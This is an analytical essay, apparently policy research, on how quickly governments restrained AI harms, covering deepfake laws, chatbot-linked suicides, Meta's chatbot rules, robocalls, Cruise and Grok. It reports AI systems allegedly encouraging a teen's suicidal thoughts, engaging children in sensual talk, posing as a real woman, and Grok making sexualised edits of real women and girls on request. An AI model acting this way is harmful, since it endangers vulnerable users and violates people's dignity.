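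The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 3 December 2024, leaving the House only weeks to act before that Congress ended. House leaders added the bill to a large government funding package, much as EU negotiators later added their own measure to the AI Act amendments. The package collapsed after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it for reasons unrelated to the bill, and the smaller package that replaced it left the bill out.

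Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the Take It Down Act in January 2025. The Senate passed it on 13 February, and the House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill between the two votes, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. That was four months after its reintroduction, which looks quick, but 19 months after the school cases.

The criminal offence applied at once, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process, so the 48-hour removal duty began on 19 May 2026, more than four months after the Grok scandal. Because Congress had written the date into the Act, no official could bring it forward in January as Davies-Jones did with the British offence. British ministers could choose the start date, which allowed them to neglect the offence for seven months but also to act within days once it became a priority.

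### The DEFIANCE Act has had the publicity without the result

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make, request or share them. It had two features thought to help a law pass quickly. Senators introduced it on 30 January 2024, within a week of the Taylor Swift images, and they could build on the text of a 2022 law that created a right to sue over real intimate images. The Senate passed it without opposition on 23 July 2024, more than four months before it first passed the Take It Down Act. But the House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

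The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025. On 13 January 2026, ten days after the Reuters report on Grok, the Senate passed it again without opposition. That vote, the last confirmed step, sent the bill to the House. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse a second time.

The Grok scandal very likely explains the timing of the second Senate vote. A written bill and a scandal were therefore enough to move one chamber within days, but they did not oblige House leaders to hold a vote. The Take It Down Act had the support of several large technology companies and a First Lady who campaigned for it. That support may explain the different outcome, though with only two bills to compare, it is hard to separate its effect from that of the bills' content. Legislators who are happy to create a crime may also worry about creating a right to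 sue, because private lawsuits can multiply in ways that prosecutions do not.

### How much of the speed came from earlier work

| Law | Trigger | First draft | Passage | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: offence of creating intimate images | Grok, January 2026 | Plan announced 16 April 2024; government clause by 22 January 2025 | 11 June 2025; Royal Assent 19 June | 6 February 2026 |
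| EU: nudification ban | Grok, January 2026 | March 2026, added to a proposal of November 2025 | Parliament 16 June 2026; Council 29 June; signed 8 July | 27 July 2026; ban applies from 2 December |
| South Korea: wider deepfake offences | Telegram reports, late August 2024 | Amends an offence of March 2020 | 26 September 2024 | 16 October 2024 |
| US: Take It Down Act | School cases, October 2023; Taylor Swift images, January 2024 | 18 June 2024 | Senate 13 February 2025; House 28 April; signed 19 May | Offences 19 May 2025; removal duty 19 May 2026 |
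| US: DEFIANCE Act | Taylor Swift images, January 2024; Grok, January 2026 | 30 January 2024 | Senate only, 23 July 2024 and 13 January 2026 | No enactment confirmed |

Of the deepfake laws, the British offence owed the least to the Grok scandal. Ministers announced the plan 661 days before the offence took effect, while the Reuters report came only 34 days before. Nobody drafted or debated any of it in January 2026. It was therefore not passed in response to the scandal, although the scandal probably determined when it took effect.

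The EU ban is a better example of new lawmaking under pressure. It was written after the scandal, and legislators signed it 186 days after the Reuters report. They saved time by adding it to a bill that already had a deadline and using the AI Act's existing fines and enforcement bodies. South Korea falls somewhere between the two because it attached new offences to an old definition. The Take It Down Act had no enacted offence to bring into force and, after the funding package failed, no other bill to attach it to.

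Having a text already written does not by itself explain why some laws passed quickly. Morelle's bill was five months old when the school cases began, and the DEFIANCE Act had already passed the Senate once when the Grok images appeared, yet neither became law quickly. The number of approvals still needed seems to explain the timing better. The British offence needed one minister's signature and got it in 12 days. South Korea needed a vote in a single chamber, which took about a month. The EU needed agreement between two institutions that had each written their own version, which took six months. An American bill needs both chambers and the president, and all three have to keep paying attention to the scandal.

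Five laws are too few to establish a rule, and four of them were included because they passed. The comparison within the United Kingdom is stronger evidence, since the scandal, the technology and much of the press coverage were the same on both sides of the Scottish border. The two sides differed in how far the law had progressed before the public heard of Grok's editing feature.

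## Chatbot harms: long delays, then sudden action

Usually only the user and the company can read a private conversation with a chatbot, whereas anyone on X could see what Grok had done to a woman's photograph. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to characters on the chatbot service Character.AI, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, and the public first heard of his case 238 days later. In the main American cases, officials took a first step within two months of the publicity but took far longer to restrain a company. Italy had restrained two chatbots in 2023 without waiting for a death.

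### Italy's urgent orders

The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, acted first against Replika, an American app whose users can make their "virtual friend" a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Journalists had tested the app and reported that it gave children unsuitable replies. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered the developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023) describes the press reports as recent but does not date them, so the authority's response probably took weeks.

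The Garante has no general power over what a chatbot tells a child, so it built its case on personal data. Replika asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but not their age, and did not block users who said they were minors. Children in Italy cannot legally make a contract for such a service, so Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal ground for processing their data. Its privacy policy was too vague to reveal any other ground. Since Luka could not tell children from adults, the Garante applied the order to everyone in Italy.

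The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows such interim measures. As with Britain's deepfake offence, only one person had to sign, because the Garante's rules let its president do so alone if a case was too urgent to convene the board. The order would lapse unless the board ratified it at its next suitable meeting, within 30 days.

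The president used the same power against ChatGPT on 30 March. Ten days earlier, a leak of users' conversations and subscribers' payment details had come to light, according to Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT* (2023). But the leak was not among the four grounds that Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list:

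- OpenAI did not properly inform people whose data it collected.
- It had no legal basis for using that data to train its models.
- ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.
- Nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

The missing age checks were pivotal to the decision, according to Clifford Chance (2023). All four problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch, 120 days before the order, so the leak seems to have determined when the Garante acted more than what it objected to.

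OpenAI blocked Italian users and asked for a meeting, which took place by video on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante said it would suspend the restriction once OpenAI met seven conditions, with a deadline of 30 April (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). The conditions included a notice explaining how OpenAI trained its models, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age gate. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023).

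The age gate relied on the age the user entered, so a 12-year-old could get past it by lying. The Garante quickly accepted this weak safeguard and asked for a plan for stronger checks by 31 May.

Replika's restriction lasted longer, for 140 days, until the Garante conditionally suspended it on 22 June 2023, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). One condition was a "cooling-off period" to stop a child the app had just refused from trying again with a different birth date. Luka set this at 24 hours and also promised to end sexual conversations for users in Italy.

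The final decisions took much longer than the interim orders. The Garante announced in *AI* that it had fined Luka €5 million, a decision it reached 798 days after its first order. It fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

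OpenAI won on jurisdiction. The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base normally takes the lead, as Ireland's did for X. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally opened its case. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge found no legal basis for treating those breaches differently and held that Italy should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland.

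Italy acted quickly in March 2023 partly because OpenAI had no recognised EU base, so any member state's authority could act against it alone. OpenAI has since set up a base in Ireland, and a regulator facing the same failure now would normally have to work through the Irish authority, although the GDPR still allows urgent national measures for up to three months.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

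No American agency clearly had the job of regulating what a chatbot said to a teenager. The United States had no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general could use general consumer law, but neither had rules written for chatbots. Bereaved families sued before any agency acted.

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) says the suit became public the next day and that The New York Times reported it first. In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), Garcia argued that the product was defectively designed, that the company had failed to warn parents, and that it had broken Florida's law on deceptive trade practices.

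Garcia's lawyers also stressed that Character.AI "is not a social media product". Section 230, a provision of American law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Her lawyers wrote that the claims concerned the company's own activities, which would put them outside that protection. The lack of sharing between users, which kept Ofcom from regulating private chatbots in Britain, helped Garcia's case in Florida.

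On 21 May 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. The ruling let the suit go ahead but did not decide whether the company was at fault.

Officials had worried about children and AI before Garcia sued. Her complaint opens with a letter from September 2023 in which 54 attorneys general described "a race against time" to protect children and asked for a study. No restrictions on Character.AI followed. On 12 December 2024, 50 days after the suit became public, the Texas attorney general announced an investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies. Two Texas families had sued Character.AI earlier that week. Illinois was among several other states that began investigating after Garcia's suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*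 (2026).

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days later. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper, became his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never intervened.

If that is right, OpenAI had information about the danger months before any official could have learned of it. It responded to the publicity on the day the Raines sued, with a blog post about helping people in distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

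### Meta's written rules

Twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's staff had written that it was acceptable for a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

The official steps came quickly:

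- On 15 August 2025, one day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and demanded records from Meta.
- On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold them accountable for harm to children.
- On 11 September, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

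The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without first suspecting a particular company of breaking the law. It asked how the companies tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children, made money from users' engagement and enforced age limits. The orders required the companies to answer but not to change their products.

Evidence that included a written policy seems to have prompted more official action than similar evidence without one. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors, but that report did not set off the same series of official actions. A company can dismiss a reporter's test as unusual or contrived more easily than it can dismiss rules its own staff approved. However, the later report may have had more effect simply because it was the second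 about Meta.

### What California required

California already had a bill when the Meta document appeared. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, 99 days after Garcia's suit became public, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, 60 days after the Reuters report and 48 days after the Raines sued. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

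SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes, among others, customer-service bots and video game characters that talk only about the game. A general assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to classify, because the same product can help a teenager with geometry and become their confidant.

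An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that includes the number of referrals they made.

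When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243 leaves a large gap because it requires the reminder only when the company knows the user is a minor, and it does not require the company to check. If a 15-year-old registers as a 19-year-old and talks to a companion for four hours, the company does not have to send the reminder unless it learns the user's real age. The Garante treated missing age checks as a central fault in both Italian cases.

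SB 243 also does not appoint an enforcement agency. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The law therefore gives future plaintiffs a clearer claim but leaves much of the enforcement to them.

Despite the publicity, California did not adopt the strictest rules proposed. An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned rewards designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed the ban. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

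New York had acted sooner, including rules for AI companions in its state budget in May 2025, before the Meta report and the Raine suit. Operators had to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they were talking to an AI. The state's attorney general could enforce the rules, which took effect that November, two months before California's. As with the EU's nudification ban, attaching the rules to a measure with its own deadline may have saved time.

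Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. The bill would stop companies from offering AI companions to minors, going well beyond the reminders California requires.

### Where the delay lay

Meta's case has no clear starting date, because the permissive rules could have affected many conversations. The closest thing to one is the death on 28 March 2025 of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old from New Jersey. The same day it reported on the Meta document, Reuters reported that he had fallen on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that claimed to be a real woman.

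| Case | Harm | What made it public | First official step | Days from harm to publicity | Days from publicity to first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | No single date | Journalists' tests | Restriction, 2 February 2023 | Unknown | Probably weeks |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, reported 20 March 2023 | Reports of the leak | Restriction, 30 March 2023 | About 0 | 10 |
| Character.AI | Setzer's death, 28 February 2024 | Lawsuit, public on 23 October 2024 | Texas investigation, 12 December 2024 | 238 | 50 |
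| Meta | Wongbandue's death, 28 March 2025 | Reuters reports, 14 August 2025 | Senate inquiry, 15 August 2025 | 139 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Raine's death, 11 April 2025 | Lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | FTC orders, 11 September 2025 | 137 | 16 |

In all three American cases, most of the delay before the first official step came before publicity (83% for Character.AI, 90% for OpenAI and nearly all for Meta). OpenAI's lag after publicity would be 10 days, not 16, if measured to a letter that the attorneys general of California and Delaware sent on 5 September. They were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, which gave them unusual influence over the company.

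The balance reverses if we measure the time until a binding restraint. On 14 October 2026, 721 days after Setzer's case became public, the states were still complaining that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary, according to the Illinois Attorney General. California's new duties bound the company by then, but no authority had made it keep minors away from its chatbots. Publicity quickly brought investigations but no order like Italy's, because no American agency had a power as simple to use as the Garante's.

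In each American case, officials were silent until a lawsuit or an internal document prompted them to respond. This makes sense because chatbot conversations are private, and a court complaint lets journalists quote messages they could not otherwise see. But neither a lawsuit nor an internal document is necessary, since Italy acted on journalists' tests in one case and a data leak in the other.

Publishing the messages may not be enough either. On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow had shared the conversations. A Belgian minister called it a serious precedent, but no order comparable to the Garante's followed, even though the GDPR also applied in Belgium.

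The later American cases also built on earlier ones. The FTC sent its orders 323 days after Garcia's suit became public, 28 days after the Meta report and 16 days after the Raines sued. All three intervals end with the same set of orders, so they don't show that agencies learned to respond faster. The Meta report probably explains much of the apparent speed in the Raine case. The dates fit Kingdon's suggestion that similar disasters close together look like a trend, but that effect can't be separated from the effect of the Meta document.

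### Whether the chatbots caused the deaths

A complaint gives one side's account, and the family's lawyers choose which messages to quote. OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and several others, so no jury decided whether the product caused Setzer's death.

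Even complete transcripts would not settle the question. Suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can observe what either boy would have done without a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Some of them would die whatever ChatGPT wrote, and it may have helped others to stay alive. Estimating the overall effect would require comparing similar people who did and did not use chatbots, and a few lawsuits can't provide that comparison.

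The uncertainty also affects how to measure the delays. The first lag starts at the date of death, but if a chatbot did contribute, the harm began earlier, since the Raines say their son mentioned suicide to ChatGPT in late 2024. If it did not, the first lag only measures how long a grieving family took to go public. The dates also don't show how many families never sued.

### Settlements, new suits and a bankruptcy

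Lawsuits continued after the settlements. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, more than 14 months after Garcia's suit became public. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

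Character.AI's developer filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general notified the court that any sale would have to address unresolved safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection, though the states reserved the right to object later. The states feared that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors.

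Character.AI planned to auction its platform and users' chat histories on 1 December. On 18 November, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced that he had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' data (Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). Five days later he challenged the auction plan. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the plan did not require the buyer to protect the chats, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). In all, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of the chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

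The states had spent almost two years investigating Character.AI, yet they obtained a monitor within 37 days of its bankruptcy. This was probably because the company now needed a court's approval to sell its assets, so the states could intervene without first proving that it had broken a consumer law. However, the monitor's task covered the sale of users' data, not what a chatbot could tell a child.

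## Cases that separate the explanations

The chatbot deaths all involved child victims, private evidence and weak legal powers, so we can't tell from them which of these mattered most. Cases where one explanation applies and another doesn't are more useful. In two American cases, authorities acted within about three weeks even though no child was harmed. Yet some well-known sexual harms to girls and women led to almost no restraint on the companies involved.

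### Fast action without child victims

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024). On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, he identified their source and ordered a company, Life Corporation, to stop, according to the department's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024).

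The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took a broader step on 8 February by releasing a declaratory ruling, an official interpretation of an existing law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed in advance, but it does not define "artificial". *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (FCC, 2024) classifies a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking. The commissioners had adopted the ruling on 2 February, and it took effect on release, 18 days after the calls.

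The FCC had done most of the work before the fake Biden calls. On 16 November 2023 it had opened an inquiry and said voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 Act. On 16 January, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general told the FCC they agreed. Nobody who commented opposed this reading. As with Britain's deepfake offence, the scandal probably determined the date of a decision that was already close.

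The ruling was also narrower than many headlines suggested. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) notes that callers may still use AI voices if they follow the older rules, including those on consent. The ruling restricts callers but not the makers of voice-cloning software.

Punishing people for robocalls took longer than interpreting the Act. The New Hampshire Department of Justice announced 123 days after the calls that a grand jury had indicted Steven Kramer on charges including felony voter suppression (*Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). In an earlier case under the same Act, the FCC imposed a $5.1 million penalty in 2023 for robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020.

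California's suspension of Cruise was a more direct restraint on a company. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and dragged them. On 24 October, 22 days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to operate them for the public.

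*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the regulations the California DMV used to suspend Cruise's permits. Two let the department act if it finds that a company's vehicles are not safe for the public, or that the company has misrepresented safety information. Another covers conduct that makes testing an unreasonable risk, and the last requires an immediate suspension when one is needed for people's safety on the road. The DMV did not need a court's permission, and Cruise had to meet the department's conditions before getting the permits back. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but it chose to halt its robotaxis nationwide.

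The crash alone may not have caused the suspension. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the DMV also acted because Cruise had failed to disclose the full details. The DMV said Cruise did not at first provide the complete video, while Cruise said it had shared the material promptly. If the DMV was right, it spent some of the 22 days finding out what had happened. If it had received the whole video on the first day, the DMV might have suspended Cruise sooner, or accepted a smaller remedy because the company had been candid.

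Doubts about robotaxis also predated the crash. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission to set safety requirements before letting the taxis expand. The DMV and the commission had overlapping authority, yet Cruise kept its permits until a serious injury and a dispute over evidence.

### Offence to national leaders

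India and Turkey reacted quickly to chatbot answers that offended officials but physically harmed no one. In February 2024 an X user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*. The user complained that Gemini had given no clear answer to similar questions about foreign leaders.

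According to Deccan Herald (2024), the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X on 23 February that the answer directly violated rule 3(1)(b) of India's rules for internet intermediaries and several provisions of criminal law. Whether the rule applies to Gemini is doubtful, because Gemini wrote the answer itself. Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* quotes a policy expert, Pranesh Prakash, who objected on technical grounds that a language model can answer the same question in opposite ways at different times. One screenshot is therefore weak evidence that a company built in a political bias.

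The ministry issued an advisory to technology companies on 1 March, seven days after Chandrasekhar's post. Companies had to comply at once and report back within 15 days, according to The Wire, and they needed government permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Other demands included labels warning that a system might be wrong, a pop-up asking users to consent, and embedded data to make AI content traceable (Internet Governance Project, 2024).

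On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement. India responded quickly, but the strictest part of its response lasted two weeks. The government never ordered Google to withdraw Gemini, and Google adjusted the answers itself. The upcoming general election may explain some of the haste, since the advisory also addressed threats to the electoral process.

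On 9 July 2025, a criminal court in Ankara blocked about 50 of Grok's posts on X, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Authorities said the posts insulted President Erdoğan, Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison, the Stockholm Center for Freedom reported, and Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation.

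A 2007 law lets Turkish authorities block individual posts on many grounds, from obscenity to insulting Atatürk, according to OSW's *Discipline and punish*. The court could therefore act on each post without examining how xAI had trained or tested Grok. People in Turkey could still use the chatbot, so the order was much narrower than the blocks Indonesia and Malaysia imposed six months later.

The Turkish order is weak evidence of a special reaction to AI, because Turkey blocks so much else. Global Voices cites a 2023 count of more than 219,000 blocked web addresses. The court was following a routine, much as Trajano argues that Indonesia and Malaysia did. Its choice of target is still revealing, because its grounds were the insults to Turkey's leaders and religion. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) notes that Grok had also removed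 posts accused of antisemitism and praise for Hitler.

An order against a foreign company works quickly only if the company complies or the government can block the service itself. In September 2025 a Turkish court banned Grok's whole account on X, citing national security and public order, but X had not enforced the ban when Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported it.

### Years of sexual harm with little restraint

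Governments knew about AI tools for undressing women long before Grok could edit photographs. DeepNude, an early nudification app, had more than 95,000 active users in 2019, according to Ding and colleagues. Its developers trained it only on images of women, and it could not make images of men. In September 2023, 34 similar services drew more than 24 million visitors in total. A survey published in 2026 found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with a combined 705 million downloads.

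California and Virginia passed laws against non-consensual sexual deepfakes in 2019 and 2020, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. But most American laws of this kind targeted the person who made or shared an image. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found that only five explicitly applied to companies or others providing the technology. Minnesota passed a broader ban in May 2026, which forbids anyone who runs a website or app from letting users nudify images with it.

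Private companies imposed some of the restraints that governments had not. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps after press coverage, and the deepfake site MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 when a company providing an essential service cut it off. The apps are hard to use as a test of how fast governments respond, because their harm built up over years with no single moment of publicity, and a regulator that shut one app would have faced many others.

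A case in Spain had a much clearer beginning. In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town of about 30,000 people, discovered that fake nude pictures of their daughters were circulating among local children. Someone had made the pictures from ordinary photographs of about 20 girls, using an app called ClothOff, and some had reached pornographic sites, according to The Irish Times (2025).

Spain's data-protection agency started quickly. It opened its case on 20 September 2023, according to Particle.news' *Spain Issues First EU Fine for AI-Generated Fake Nude Under GDPR*. But it did not announce a penalty until 6 November 2025, 778 days later. Reuters' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025) reported that the agency had fined one person for sharing the images. The fine was €2,000, reduced to €1,200 for prompt payment. In separate criminal proceedings, about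 15 minors received a year of supervised release.

The agency treated the altered photographs as personal data, according to ECIJA's *Misuse of deepfakes in Spain* (2025), so it had a suitable law. The Italian authority had used the same European regulation earlier in 2023 to restrain Replika and ChatGPT within weeks. Yet none of these accounts of the Spanish case mentions an order against ClothOff. The law and the 20 child victims did not lead the agency to restrain the app quickly. An app whose owners are abroad or hard to identify can ignore a regulator more easily than OpenAI can, which may be why the agency pursued a local user.

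### What changed between Grok's two scandals

The use of Grok to undress women in photographs first made news eight months before governments acted on it. Maiberg (2025) reported the practice for the news site 404 Media on 6 May 2025, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had found users replying "remove her clothes" to women's photographs. Newcombe reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok refused to make people fully nude but would put them in lingerie or a bikini. Neither Newcombe's article nor the other coverage from that month mentions action by a regulator. India sent X its notice 241 days after Maiberg's report.

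The scale was very different. Newcombe describes dozens of users in May, in a trend that seems to have started in Kenya. The January estimate by Conger and colleagues was at least 1.8 million images.

Ease of use changed less than the January headlines suggested. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) explains that Grok was unusual because someone who wanted a fake nude could create and publish it with one public reply, instead of having to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. But the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) dates this kind of editing to about April 2025, so the shortcut already existed when Maiberg wrote.

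xAI then made the tool better. In July 2025 it introduced a model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, several days before the launch date that The Independent gave for the feature. The button sent users to Grok's own website, where they could edit the picture and then post the result on X.

Both scandals were public. By May 24, one altered image from that month had 121,700 views, according to the Nigerian fact-checking group Dubawa. Officials who looked for the abuse could have found it then. In December, however, Musk promoted the trend himself.

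The reports from May describe women, but on 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two girls whose ages it put at 12 to 16. Officials therefore had evidence involving minors before they took their first steps in January.

The laws had hardly changed between May and January. The Indonesian, Malaysian, EU and British rules that authorities relied on in January were already in force when Maiberg's report appeared in May. The main exception was the US Take It Down Act, which became law 13 days after the report. Existing laws gave governments the power to act in January, but they don't explain why governments had not acted in May.

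xAI's own reaction may explain some of the earlier silence. After Maiberg's report, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Officials who believed the problem was solved had little reason to open a case. In January X's first concession was to restrict the tool to paying subscribers, which looked much less like a solution.

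American officials also received a specific warning between the two scandals. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. On 14 August the Consumer Federation of America sent its *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), signed by 14 other groups, to the Federal Trade Commission, federal prosecutors and attorneys general. The setting was not then available for real photographs that users uploaded, but the groups warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment and "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

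California's attorney general opened an investigation 153 days after that letter, but only 11 days after Reuters reported the flood of images. The federation had repeated its request on 5 January in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026), asking, "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?" Visible harm moved officials much more than the first letter had, even though that letter made an accurate prediction and included a list of laws.

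### Which explanations survive

The table shows whether each of the four explanations was present. "Text already written" includes a draft rule or interpretation as well as a bill. For Grok in May 2025, the table shows the position in Britain, where Ofcom had authority over X and Parliament was already considering the offence of creating intimate images.

| Case | Usable law | Child victims | Authority over the right company | Text already written | Result |
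|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocalls, US, 2024 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Order in 16 days, ruling in 18 |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Suspension in 22 days |
| Gemini, India, 2024 | Present, though a doubtful fit | Absent | Present | Absent | Advisory in 7 days, softened 14 days later |
| Grok's insults, Turkey, 2025 | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | About 50 posts blocked |
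| Nudification apps, US, from 2019 | Mostly absent | Present | Mostly absent | Absent at first | Little restraint on the apps for years |
| Almendralejo, Spain, 2023 | Present | Present | Absent in practice | Absent | One person fined after 778 days |
| Grok undressing women, Britain, May 2025 | Present | None reported | Present | Present | No order reported |

None of the four explanations looks sufficient. Harm to children isn't necessary, since all four fast responses happened without it. A text written in advance helped the FCC, but officials in California and Turkey didn't need a new text because they could apply existing rules.

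A usable law and authority over the right company look more like requirements. Both were present in every fast case, and at least one was missing for the nudification apps and in Almendralejo. But they don't guarantee speed, since the Biden robocalls and Grok in May 2025 have the same four marks in the table and opposite results. Something outside the table must also matter. Two obvious candidates are the amount of publicity and whether the company appears to have fixed the problem.

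Publicity doesn't make every government respond quickly. In January 2026, Mudgway and Lensen wrote in *Sexualised deepfakes on X are a sign of things to come* that New Zealand's government had so far been silent about Grok. They thought the country's Privacy Act might cover the images, but warned that investigations under it could take years.

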